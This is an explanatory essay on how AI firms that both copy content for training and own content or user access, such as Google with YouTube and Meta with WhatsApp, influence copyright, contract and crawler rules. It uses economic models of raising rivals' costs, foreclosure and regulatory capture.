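# How firms on both sides of an AI rule shape the resulting rules

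## What does it mean for a firm to be on both sides of an AI rule?

Google builds AI models and owns the video site YouTube. Google argues in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) that training a model on publicly available web data is lawful in the United States. YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) prohibit people from accessing the site with scrapers or other automated tools without written permission, except for public search engines that follow the site's crawling instructions. Google therefore gains from loose rules when it collects material and from strict ones when others collect from it.

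Developers train models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT by gathering very large amounts of text, images, audio and video and adjusting the model until it predicts them well. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that it used more than ten trillion tokens of text for its Muse Spark model (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers get much of their training data from the web with crawlers, which are programs that visit pages one after another and save copies. Extracting material from a site with such a program is called scraping. Developers now also sell agents, which can log in to a website and shop or book there for a user, so site owners have to deal with software that uses their sites as well as software that copies them.

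An access rule is any law, precedent, standard or order that decides who may copy, scrape or use someone else's material or service, and on what terms. As an AI developer, a dual-role firm uses the kind of material or service such a rule governs. It also owns or controls such material or services, as a holder of data, content or distribution (a route to users, such as a messaging app with a large audience). A firm can control material it doesn't own. People who upload videos to YouTube keep their ownership but grant YouTube a royalty-free licence that extends to its affiliates' business, so Google decides who may collect videos that mostly belong to others. A rule may therefore help video makers without helping YouTube, or help YouTube without helping them.

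A dual role is different from what economists call a two-sided market, which is a business that serves two groups of customers who need each other, as a payment card serves shoppers and shops. YouTube is a two-sided market because it brings viewers to advertisers. A publisher that sells subscriptions to lawyers and also builds a legal AI tool has a dual role but doesn't run a two-sided market.

A dual role does not in itself make a firm hypocritical, although critics often make that charge. The International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP) spent two years compiling a dossier against Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and X. Its director general, John Phelan, complained that while these companies ask for exceptions for their own training, "they're demanding everybody else get prior written permission before using their content." The Decoder, in *Tech's data double standard*, points out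 that some of the evidence is weak because it includes chatbots' "admissions" about what their makers trained them on. But the companies' terms are public, and ICMP has a point about the clauses restricting use of their content. It is harder to say whether the companies are being hypocritical. Copyright law can permit a copy that a contract forbids, and Google also says that website owners should be able to refuse the use of their content, so its two positions may be self-serving without contradicting each other.

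Universities have the same mixture of interests but attract much less suspicion. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who want to train AI on scholarly work, and in-house publishers who hope to do business with outsiders who want MIT's own work. The institution can have both interests without anyone there being insincere.

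A balanced rule applies the same terms to a firm as an owner of content and as a user of it. If Google may train on any public web page, a balanced rule lets a rival train on public YouTube videos; if YouTube may block every crawler, a newspaper may block Google's. An entrenching rule leaves incumbents better placed against rivals and entrants than a workable alternative would. A rule can be both. Suppose a law made every developer buy a licence for everything it collects from others. The rule would be balanced, because Google would face the same terms as buyer and seller. But it could also be entrenching, because Google has already trained on at least 70 million YouTube clips, according to The Decoder, while a start-up would have to buy licences.

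Google uses "balanced copyright frameworks" to mean that the law should protect training while developers give site owners a way to opt out. That is a balance between developers and rights holders, and it does not address what YouTube owes to a rival developer.

### Eight firms and their two roles

The best evidence of what developers take from others is fairly new. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 of these summaries. Meta, OpenAI and xAI (which develops Grok and shares an owner with the social network X) each answered yes for all six kinds of source: public datasets, licensed data, private data from third parties, their own crawling, user data and synthetic data. Google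 answered only three of the six questions, and Microsoft answered some in prose where the form calls for a yes or no.

Nobody audits the summaries that firms file. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Of the summaries the lab has graded, none from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or OpenAI got better than a C+ for transparency. So the summaries are decent evidence of what kinds of material a firm takes, but poor evidence of how much it takes or from whom.

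Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* lists licensed, proprietary and open-source datasets and web-crawled data, and Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* adds a licence to train on New York Times content. The Decoder reports that The Atlantic traced at least 15.8 million YouTube videos, downloaded without permission, to datasets that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others used for training. Meta and Amazon replied that they believe their use is lawful. *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service* (Confino, 2024) reports that Google had agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year to train on its content.

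*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* is a useful survey of access to users, as opposed to data. It comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre wary of early intervention in AI markets. The entries for Thomson Reuters and Disney are based on their well-known businesses, since neither is among the providers in the lab's list.

| Firm | What it takes from others | What it holds that others want |
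|---|---|---|
| Google | Public web pages; paid access to some closed content, and to Reddit's posts | YouTube's videos; Search, Gmail and Android as routes to users |
| Meta | Crawled web pages, public datasets, licensed data | Public posts on Facebook and Instagram; WhatsApp's audience |
| Microsoft | Datasets of YouTube videos; models from OpenAI | The Office programs, where its assistant Copilot sits; LinkedIn and GitHub |
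| Amazon | Crawled web pages, open datasets, New York Times articles under licence | Its shop, which other companies' shopping agents want to enter |
| X/xAI | Crawled web pages, licensed images, datasets from third parties | Posts on X |
| Thomson Reuters | Court opinions; AI models from outside developers | The Westlaw legal database and its editorial notes; Reuters news |
| Disney | AI tools that other companies build | Films, series and characters |
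| OpenAI | Crawled web pages, licensed and private data | ChatGPT's audience; its models' answers, which rivals could train on |

Disney and OpenAI are at opposite ends of the group. Disney is mainly a content owner, and its AI role is small enough that some would leave it out. OpenAI began with almost no content of its own, and Confino recalls that it told the House of Lords it could not build its technology without copyrighted material. But ICMP found a clause requiring written consent in OpenAI's terms too, and firms such as Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow now run their services inside ChatGPT. A successful developer ends up holding something others want, so OpenAI's row would have looked quite different a few years ago.

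The value of the right-hand column is open to dispute. ICLE argues that large platforms have not turned their data into a decisive lead over AI start-ups, citing ChatGPT. That's a fair point about data, but it's weaker for distribution, where ICLE's own case study is WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to keep out companies whose main service is an AI assistant. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures, and the European Commission and Brazil's authority opened inquiries. Meta says that WhatsApp's business tools exist for firms to talk to customers and that general chatbots would strain its resources. ICLE notes that ChatGPT and Copilot have other ways to reach people, but some smaller assistants don't.

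### Four kinds of access rule

Copyright comes first, because training involves copying and copyright gives authors control over copies. The main American exception is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Google is arguing about the purpose of the use when it calls training "transformative" and "non-expressive". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026), recalls that copyright holders once made a similar case against search engines. EU law has a written exception for text and data mining, which copyright owners can opt out of, at least for commercial developers, by reserving their rights.

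Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an anti-circumvention law, forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A developer can therefore face a claim for how it accessed a video even if it has an argument that copying the video was fair use. Computer-access law, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States, forbids entering a computer system without authorisation. It applies to AI agents as well as scrapers. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent entered customers' accounts while posing as a human visitor.

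Terms of service are the contract a site offers its visitors, and they can forbid things that copyright would allow. Facebook's *Automated Data Collection* (2025) is typical in forbidding automated collection without permission, whether or not the visitor has logged in. Such terms restrict access only as far as courts will enforce them, and enforcement is least certain against visitors who never opened an account.

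A firm can also use contracts to gain access to other people's content. In October 2026 publishers and advertisers complained to antitrust authorities in the EU and the UK about Meta's new business terms. They believe the terms would let Meta put whatever they publish into its AI products, without any limits, and Meta disputes this. Angela Mills Wade of the European Publishers Council said that keeping a business page "should not confer general rights over a publisher's website" (Rijo 2026, *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*). Meta delayed the terms by three weeks and then paused them. The advertising terms still in force let it crawl advertisers' sites, including for training (Southern 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). So Meta uses contracts both to keep crawlers off Facebook and to get its own crawlers onto other people's sites.

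An opt-out signal is a machine-readable statement that tells crawlers what a site's owner does not allow. Owners usually put it in robots.txt, a small text file on the site, where they can, for example, name Google-Extended to keep pages out of Google's model training. The file does not itself block crawlers. Their operators can choose whether to obey it, unless the law gives the signal force, as the EU's text and data mining exception does when an owner properly reserves their rights. Companies differ in how precisely they describe their compliance. xAI states that it honours opt-out signals, while Meta, asked in the EU form what measures it takes, refers the reader to its page for developers.

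### Where the rules come from

Courts make access rules by deciding cases. A precedent is a decision that later courts follow. They must follow one from a higher court in the same system, and they may find others persuasive. A trial judge's ruling on fair use binds no other judge, so appeals matter much more than first rulings. A company that isn't a party to a case can still try to influence it by asking to file an amicus ("friend of the court") brief, a written argument about how the case should come out or how a ruling would affect others.

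People other than the company that controls the material sometimes sue over its use. In October 2026 a court let content creators proceed with a claim that Apple scraped their YouTube videos to train video models (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). The outcome will also affect YouTube's position.

Standards bodies write the technical conventions that software follows. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an association of engineers, published robots.txt as a formal standard in 2022. Anyone may take part, though it helps to have an employer who pays for the time. Such a standard is voluntary until a statute, a contract or a judge refers to it.

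A consultation is a government's request for written views before it makes or changes a rule. Companies, trade bodies and private citizens can all reply, but officials don't have to act on any of the replies. Parliamentary inquiries gather views in person. For example, on 13 January 2026 Roxanne Carter, who leads Google's policy work on intellectual property, gave evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026) inquiry. A company's lawyers write its terms of service alone, with no consultation or inquiry, and a judge reviews them only if somebody sues.

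There are two rival views of how dual-role firms, which both copy and are targets for copying, affect AI rules. In the first, mixed interests produce balanced rules. Rules that are too strict or too loose hurt such a firm, so it should argue for terms it could accept in both roles, and lawmakers get advice that already contains the compromise. In the second, mixed interests produce rules that entrench these firms. Copyright, contract and anti-circumvention law are separate, so a firm can seek freedom under one and control under another. It may even accept a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more.

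If mixed interests produce balance, Google's stakes in fair use and in YouTube should each moderate what it asks for on the other. If they produce entrenchment, Google can keep asking for everything it wants on both.

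## When does such a firm gain from a balanced rule, and when from a lopsided one?

Google's interests as a user and as an owner of material can moderate each other only if they are roughly equal in size and nothing else about the rule matters more to Google. An example with invented numbers shows when that holds. A platform owns 8 units of training material, such as large collections of video. To build a good model, it needs another 10 units from outside owners, such as newspapers and photographers. A start-up owns no material, so it needs the platform's 8 units as well as the same outside 10. An access rule sets a price, p, that every developer must pay for each unit of someone else's material.

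The platform pays 10p to the outside owners and collects 8p from the start-up, so the rule costs it 2p overall. The start-up pays 18p and the outside owners receive 20p. If p is 0.5, the platform loses 1, the start-up loses 9 and the outside owners gain 10. The rule is balanced because the platform sells on the same terms as it buys.

These figures support a balanced rule. The start-up wants a price near zero and the outside owners want a high one, while the price matters so little to the platform that it can accept a moderate one. A legislator seeking a compromise could reasonably consult the platform.

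Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, made much the same argument about authors. A novelist borrows plots and characters from earlier books, and later novelists borrow from hers. Strong copyright raises what she earns from a finished book but also raises the cost of writing the next one. Authors might therefore want limited protection for their own sake, at the level that best balances these two interests. But Landes and Posner were describing the choice an author would make before she knew how much she would borrow from others and they from her. They noted that the first generation of authors, with nobody to borrow from, had less reason to strike the right balance.

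Large AI developers already know what they own and have already done much of their copying. Suppose the platform copied the 10 outside units while copying was free, and the new price applies only to later copying. The platform then pays nothing and collects 8p, so it wants the highest price the start-up can pay. This advantage fades as the old material becomes outdated, but until then the platform has the same interests as an ordinary seller.

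### What happens when the start-up competes with the platform

So far the example covers only payments. Now suppose that, before any payments, the platform earns 30 and the start-up earns 12 if both are in the market, while the platform earns 45 if it is alone. The table shows what each party ends up with under four rules.

| Rule | Platform | Start-up | Outside owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying of everything | 30 | 12 | 0 |
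| Every unit costs 0.5 | 29 | 3 | 10 |
| Every unit costs 0.7 | 38 | quits | 7 |
| Split rule | 45 | quits | 0 |

The start-up can afford its bill of 18p only if p is below two-thirds. At p = 0.7 it would owe 12.6, more than it earns, so it quits. The platform then loses its only customer for the 8 units and pays the outside owners 7, but it has the market to itself and keeps 38.

The split rule lets a firm copy other people's material freely and withhold its own. Anyone may withhold, but this helps the platform more. The platform can put its videos behind a login, technical locks and enforceable terms, while a newspaper that wants readers from search engines has to leave its pages open. If the start-up cannot survive without the 8 units, the platform gets the outside 10 for nothing, faces no competitor and earns 45.

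The moderate price of 0.5 is therefore the worst of the four outcomes for the platform, because it pays for outside material and still has to compete with the start-up. Any price between 0.5 and two-thirds is slightly worse, because the platform pays more and the start-up stays. Once the start-up has quit, only a price above 1.6 would leave the platform with less than 29. Because the platform has so little stake in the payments, the 15 it would gain from the start-up's departure determines which price it prefers, even though that small stake was supposed to make it a good judge of the price.

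The price of 0.7 is also a balanced rule, in that everyone pays the same, but it is entrenching because the start-up could have survived at 0.5.

Outside owners might accept such a rule. Their income rises with the price to about 13.3, then drops when the start-up quits and leaves them with one buyer. But at a price of 1.4 they would collect 14 from the platform alone, and the platform would keep 31, more than it gets under free copying. So the platform and the owners can both do better by agreeing on a price that no start-up can pay. AI companies and publishers could still reach such a settlement despite their public quarrels.

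All of this depends on the start-up leaving. Investors can keep an AI company going at a loss for years if they expect profits later, so a platform that asks for a high price risks its rivals staying in the market. If investors kept this start-up going at 0.7, the platform would have 28.6, less than it has at the moderate price.

### Raising rivals' costs

The platform's interest in the 0.7 price is an example of what economists call "raising rivals' costs", where a firm gains by making its competitors' inputs more expensive or scarcer, even at some expense to itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, where a firm sells cheaply until a competitor gives up and then raises its prices again. Predatory pricing is expensive for a large firm, which loses money on more sales than its victim does and may never recover the losses. Raising a rival's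 costs can be profitable right away, even if the rival stays in business, because the rival sells less and the firm can then charge more or sell more.

Salop and Scheffman included government regulation among the ways a dominant firm can raise its rivals' costs. A mandatory product standard, for example, might shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing. They also cited the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage agreement in coal mining raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for large, mechanised ones. The agreement had lopsided effects even though it set the same wage for every company.

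The fuller model is in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), the working paper behind Salop and Scheffman (1987). A dominant firm faces many small rivals that take the market price as given, and it can choose some measure that raises everyone's costs. The measure pays if it lifts the market price by more than it lifts the firm's own average cost, with the firm's output held fixed. In symbols, the condition is

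ΔC < ΔM ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × r))

Here ΔC is the rise in the firm's own average cost, ΔM is the rise in its rivals' marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer), and s is the rivals' market share. The elasticities d and r measure how strongly buyers cut back and rivals expand when the price rises. The right-hand side is the rise in the market price. The strategy works best when buyers have no alternatives and the measure raises rivals' costs much more than the firm's own.

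The start-up in the example pays a lump sum for its training material, which doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. ΔM is therefore zero, and the platform gains only if the start-up leaves, which is why 0.5 was such a bad price for the platform. As Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, the early theoretical work dealt with variable costs, so it does not carry over directly to one-off payments for data.

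A royalty on each answer a model gives would be a variable cost. Suppose the rule charges half a cent per answer for each unit of material, an answer sells for a dollar, and the platform supplies 60 of every 100 answers. The start-up's cost rises by 9 cents an answer. If d is 1 and r is 2, the market price rises by 4 cents. The platform owes outside owners 5 cents an answer, so it would lose from the royalty if it only bought material. But it also collects 4 cents on every answer the start-up sells, which brings its net cost down to about 2.6 cents an answer, less than the rise in price. The platform therefore comes out ahead with the start-up still in business. So a moderate price can suit a dual-role firm if the payments rise with use.

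The model has a similar result for vertical integration, where one firm owns successive stages of production, such as the data, the AI model and the product that reaches users. When the price of an input rises, a firm that makes some of it pays more only for the part it buys, while competitors that make none pay more for all of it. In the example, the platform owns 8 of the 18 units it uses. Even if none of those 8 were sold, a price rise would cost it only 56% of what it costs the start-up.

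Salop and Scheffman also showed that a firm can gain by buying more of an input than it needs, and paying more than the input is worth to it, because this raises the price for everyone else. A platform might sign a generous licence with a publisher for that reason. This would be hard to prove, because their test compares the price of the input with the value of what it adds to the firm's output, and it's difficult to say what one newspaper's archive adds to a model.

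Salop and Scheffman's analysis gives antitrust authorities three things to check: whether the conduct is profitable, whether it injures competitors and whether it harms consumers. The 0.7 price in the example meets the first two conditions. Consumers probably lose as well, since the platform alone earns 45 and the two firms together earned 42, and higher prices are the likeliest reason for the difference. But lower costs could also explain it, and Salop and Scheffman found that the overall effect on welfare was ambiguous when the firm already had market power. Rivals can even gain. If entry is difficult, a cost that falls on the whole industry may raise every firm's profits, which they called more collusive than predatory. An expensive rule for AI training could similarly benefit all the established developers.

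The theory became controversial when lawyers tried to use it. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed that courts ask whether a firm had put its rivals at a large enough cost disadvantage that it could raise its own price. Liebeler, a critic, noted that the Supreme Court had by then begun to demand proof of harm to competition, not only to the competitors who complained. His worry also applies to AI, since a start-up that fails because of a poor product looks, from outside, a lot like one that fails because of what it had to pay for data.

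### Why a platform may refuse to sell

Under the split rule the platform withholds its 8 units rather than raising their price. Economists call this input foreclosure. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, define foreclosure as a dominant firm's denial of proper access to an essential good, with the aim of extending its power into a neighbouring market. A good is essential if users who are denied it cannot cheaply duplicate it. The denial can be partial, as when a firm charges a very high price or favours some users over others.

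In the 1970s, Robert Bork and Richard Posner of the Chicago School argued that this strategy makes little sense. They reasoned that a chain of production yields only one monopoly profit, which the owner of the essential input can collect by charging for the input, so the owner would lose money by excluding a good customer.

The objection holds in some versions of the example. Suppose the start-up reaches people the platform cannot reach, and earns 20 instead of 12. Letting it in costs the platform 15, but the start-up can pay more than that for the 8 units. At a fee of 18, the platform ends up with 48, more than it would have with the market to itself. If the start-up earns only 12, it cannot cover the platform's loss, and the platform refuses. The split rule therefore lets the platform decide, and the platform will tend to admit companies that serve different customers and refuse those that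 compete for its own.

Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, gave a more general reply. An archive owner with no AI model could ask a developer for a high fee on the promise that few others will get a licence. Once that developer has paid, the owner gains by selling more licences. Developers foresee this and offer less, so the owner never collects the full monopoly profit. If the owner merges with one of the developers, each licence sold to a competitor reduces its own earnings, so it no longer wants to sell. The same owner may therefore license its archive while it has no model and withhold it once it has one. On this account, the motive to withhold comes from owning both the archive and a model, not from owning the archive alone.

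Rey and Tirole show that a balanced rule requiring owners to offer everyone the same terms, which legislators who worry about foreclosure often want, can restore the monopoly it was meant to prevent. If an owner must sell every later licence at the same high price as the first, early buyers can trust it not to discount and will pay more. Rey and Tirole leave aside the benefits a ban on discrimination may have, so their result is not a general case against uniform prices.

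Hart and Tirole did not think vertical integration was always harmful. A company may invest more in an archive if it can use the archive in its own products instead of depending on a buyer who might later demand better terms. They concluded that it was hard to give antitrust authorities clear-cut advice, but that mergers deserved most scrutiny when the firms were large or efficient and when outsiders had dealt with them a great deal. By that standard, a platform that closes an archive other developers already use does more harm than one that never opened it.

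*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) applies the theory to generative AI, where the input is access to a company's AI model rather than its data. It works out when an integrated provider can profit from giving downstream rivals worse access without changing the price. Its economic model assumes a single dominant provider, though the paper counts three major ones selling to businesses in April 2026. The one-platform example has the same weakness.

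### Can the start-up do without the platform's data?

If the start-up can replace the 8 units at no cost, the platform gains nothing from the split rule. The start-up copies the outside 10 for free and stays, and the platform earns 30, as under free copying. A price on material also becomes much less attractive to the platform. The start-up now pays only 10p and survives up to a price of 1.2. At 0.7 the platform earns 23 instead of 38, because it pays for the outside material and has no customer for its own. The platform still prefers a price to free copying in the narrow range between 1.2 and 1.5, where it can pay and the start-up cannot.

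A costly replacement is more realistic. Suppose it costs the start-up 5 to produce something as good as the 8 units. The start-up will enter whether or not the platform supplies it, so the platform might as well sell it the 8 units for a little under 5, and it ends up with nearly 35. Rey and Tirole likewise conclude that an integrated owner will usually want to supply its rivals to some extent if they can turn to an inferior substitute. Signed licences between a platform and its competitors therefore don't prove that the platform lacks power, since it may have agreed to them only because its rivals had an alternative.

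Synthetic data, which developers generate with a model or a simulation instead of collecting it, is one possible substitute. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) argues that newcomers may be able to compete this way only where people understand the subject well enough to simulate it, as with protein folding or image production. Training a model on synthetic data alone can cause model collapse, in which rare cases vanish from the model's output. Developers can avoid this by mixing in real data, so they still need some. The paper adds that an incumbent can also use the data it has collected to build better simulations.

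ChatGPT's success suggests that a start-up can do without a platform's data for text. This is harder for video, because so much of it is on one site. The split rule's value to a platform probably depends on the kind of material, so the same company could sensibly want different rules for text and video.

### Several platforms that need each other

The strongest argument that dual roles lead to fair terms comes from patents. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) describes industries such as semiconductors, where one chip may infringe many companies' patents. If IBM and Intel can each stop the other's production, neither gains from a fight, so they sign a cross-licence that lets each use the other's patents, often without royalties. If one portfolio is stronger, the company with the weaker one makes an upfront balancing payment. Shapiro, who had done work for Intel, thought these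 agreements were good for competition because they let engineers design chips without fear of a lawsuit.

Suppose a second platform enters the example with 8 units of a different kind, and each platform needs the other's. Under the split rule, either could cut the other off, so they would probably swap access to their material. This looks like the balance that Landes and Posner had in mind, and self-interest is enough to produce it.

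The start-up has nothing to swap, and under the split rule both platforms can refuse it. A uniform price also hurts it more than before. It now needs 26 units, so it has to quit once p passes 0.46, whereas with one platform it could survive a price of 0.5. Each platform pays for 18 units and is paid for 16, so it still loses only 2p. Reciprocity protects companies that have something to swap, and the more of them there are, the more a company with nothing to swap has to pay.

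Shapiro raised this problem in discussing Intel's policy of trading "IP for IP", sharing its intellectual property with companies that shared theirs. When the workstation maker Intergraph sued Intel over patents, Intel countersued and withdrew the trade secrets that Intergraph used to design its machines. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case over this conduct and settled it, and an appeals court later ruled for Intel in Intergraph's own suit. Shapiro was sympathetic to Intel, but he asked whether such policies help firms get through the patent thicket or let dominant firms set up private legal regimes that hold back upstarts.

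Publishers and platforms could make training material available to newcomers by pooling it and licensing the whole package to anyone who pays. Owners of complementary patents sometimes do this, as nine patent holders did for the MPEG-2 video standard. The US Justice Department accepted that pool because it contained only patents that a manufacturer needed together. Owners of competing patents can use a pool to fix prices, and owners of interchangeable news archives could do the same.

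A second platform may also rescue the start-up. Hart and Tirole describe bandwagons, in which one supplier joins with a developer and a second supplier then joins with the excluded developer to keep it in business as a customer. A platform with plenty of data and a weak model would have good reason to do this.

If the two platforms' material is interchangeable, the start-up needs only one of them, so refusal by the other does it less harm. But the remaining supplier then faces less competition and can charge more. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) presents a model in which foreclosure can still happen when other suppliers are free to respond. This depends on whether the first supplier can stick to its refusal, and Hart and Tirole complained that models of foreclosure often assume an integrated firm can commit not to undercut its rival.

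The analogy between data and patents is also weaker because platforms need not be exposed to each other's lawsuits. A chip maker can infringe a patent without knowing it, so every large company risks being sued by every other. But a platform that keeps its material locked up and copies only from the open web risks suits from outside owners, not from other platforms. Reciprocity needs mutual exposure, so it should be strongest among platforms that have already copied from each other. Any of them that sued would have to defend its own past copying.

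### Outside owners who can refuse

So far in the example, the outside owners accept whatever price the rule sets. If the law lets them refuse, the platform's position changes more than the start-up's, because the platform loses the free or cheap material that all its good outcomes depend on.

The right to refuse has most force for large publishers, record companies and organisations that act for many owners. One photographer among millions can refuse without affecting the model. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) says that it would be prohibitively expensive for dozens of AI companies to find and negotiate with millions of scattered creators.

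Suppose the outside 10 units belong to ten owners, each of whom has something every developer needs. If each asks for 5, the total of 50 is more than even a platform with no competitor can earn, so nobody builds a model. Shapiro traces this problem to the French economist Cournot, who in 1838 studied brass makers buying copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Because the two monopolists set their prices independently, brass cost more than if one company had controlled both metals, and the monopolists earned less. A platform facing owners like these has good reason to argue that training should require no permission.

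If one company speaks for all the outside owners, it can sell to both developers or offer the platform an exclusive licence. The platform will pay up to 15 extra for exclusivity, because it gains that much from the start-up's absence. The start-up can pay at most 12 to stay in, so the owners do better by selling to the platform alone. This matches a variant of Hart and Tirole's model in which supplies are scarce and a developer joins with a supplier to keep them from its competitors. Similarly, according to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Alcoa allegedly made contracts with electric utilities in 1914 under which they withheld power from rival aluminium producers. A stronger right for creators can therefore exclude start-ups, even though creators gain from it and no platform wrote it.

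The law may also leave it unclear whether owners can refuse to allow copying. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) observes that well-funded companies can experiment with a mix of licences and fair use litigation, while required licensing would cost millions if not billions of dollars. If defending the copying in court costs 13, the platform can pay but the start-up cannot, and once the start-up has gone the platform keeps 32. The platform then has little reason to want the question settled quickly, even though it would prefer free copying to the moderate price if it had to choose.

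### What firms should argue if each theory is right

Each theory predicts different requests from dual-role firms. We learn little from a request for free copying of outside material, because a firm that favours balance, a firm that wants the split rule and a firm afraid of ten stubborn owners would all make it. What the firm says about its own material is more informative.

| Theory | What firms should argue and do | What would count against it |
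|---|---|---|
| Balance | Ask for moderate terms and accept them for their own material; take the same line in court, in standards bodies and in consultations | Free use of others' material combined with strict control of their own |
| Raising rivals' costs | Support paid licences, technical standards or paperwork that they can afford and newcomers cannot, above all after they have collected their own data | Opposition to such costs even where rivals would suffer more |
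| Input foreclosure | Ask for the split rule: fair use for what they copy, and contracts, locks and computer-access law for what they own; refuse direct competitors and license others | Open licences to direct competitors who had no substitute |
| Reciprocity | Trade access with other large owners and seldom sue them; sue companies that have nothing to trade | Frequent lawsuits between large owners, or equal terms for start-ups |

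Raising rivals' costs and foreclosure can lead the same firm to take different positions. A platform that wants the split rule opposes paid licences because they cost it money. If it expects to lose that argument, it prefers a price high enough to drive out the start-up over the moderate price. So a firm that fights a licensing bill and then supports an expensive version of it hasn't necessarily changed its mind about creators.

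A firm may also have honest reasons for refusing to share, such as privacy or the cost of running the service. Foreclosure theory predicts that the firm will refuse rivals in particular, so those reasons can be tested by looking at whom it refuses. If a platform blocks crawlers to protect its users' privacy, we would expect it to block its advertisers' and partners' crawlers as well as those of rival AI developers.

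OpenAI is a useful case because its holdings have grown since it started. If a firm's holdings shape its arguments, OpenAI should have become stricter about what others may do with ChatGPT's answers as those answers became valuable, while its view on the use of other people's books and articles should have stayed the same.

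## How can one tell that a rule has been captured?

It is usually easy to find out what a firm asked for, but much harder to tell whether lawmakers wrote a rule because the firm asked or would have written it anyway. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own. Commentators on AI often allege capture, and some rest important arguments on the claim. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes technology-specific laws partly because companies like Google and Facebook would probably shape any law meant to constrain them. Scholars have disagreed for decades about what would count as evidence of capture.

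### How an industry gets the rule it wants

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Companies can't compel people as a government can, so an industry that wants to use this power gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money, in return. Voters rarely stop it, because a rule that costs each of them a little isn't worth learning about. Stigler listed four things that industries seek: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitutes and complementary products, and help in fixing prices. Industries tend to prefer entry control to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Quotas on oil imports cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied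 the industry just as well.

Stigler took some of his evidence from the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and every state limited the weight of trucks. The limits were stricter in states where railways ran short hauls, and so competed with trucks, and looser in states with many farm trucks or good roads. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so didn't compete with the railway, but only 7,000 if it served two or more.

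Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. In 1959 the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. His theory therefore doesn't imply that the biggest firms always win, and an AI law that exempted small developers would fit it. Scholars now treat Stigler's article as a founding text on regulatory capture, though he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

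Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) dealt with several groups competing over one rule. In his model a politician sets a price, p, to win as much support as possible. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers pay more, and grows with the industry's profit, π. The politician's best price satisfies

dπ/dp = −Mₚ ÷ Mπ

Here Mₚ is the change in support when the price rises a little, and Mπ is the change when profit rises a little. At the price a monopolist would choose, dπ/dp is zero, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases consumers. The politician therefore sets the price below the monopoly level but usually above the competitive one, so the industry gains, though less than it could.

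A dual-role firm is already on both sides of such a price. In the invented example of the platform and the start-up, an increase in p costs the platform only a ninth of what it costs the start-up. If support follows money, a politician choosing among moderate prices can largely ignore the platform and weigh the start-up against the outside owners. The platform's mixed interests make it indifferent to the price, but that doesn't make it a good adviser.

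The platform starts to care about the price when it is high enough to drive out the start-up, since the platform and the outside owners both do better at 1.4 than at 0.5. Peltzman's politician would choose 1.4 unless consumers noticed what it cost them. Newspapers might well report this as a compromise between AI companies and creators, so the appearance of compromise doesn't show that anyone looked after the public.

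Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how such a rule can also look virtuous. While reviewing proposed federal regulations, he was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of costly ones. His model was the law that closes bars on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut. Regulators like the law because it is easy to administer. In the same way, privacy campaigners and a social network might both support a ban on scraping profiles. Authors who want paid licences fit the Baptist role less well, since they would receive the money. Because their supporters had paid for them, Yandle expected such rules to last until an outside change, such as a new technology, made the protection less valuable.

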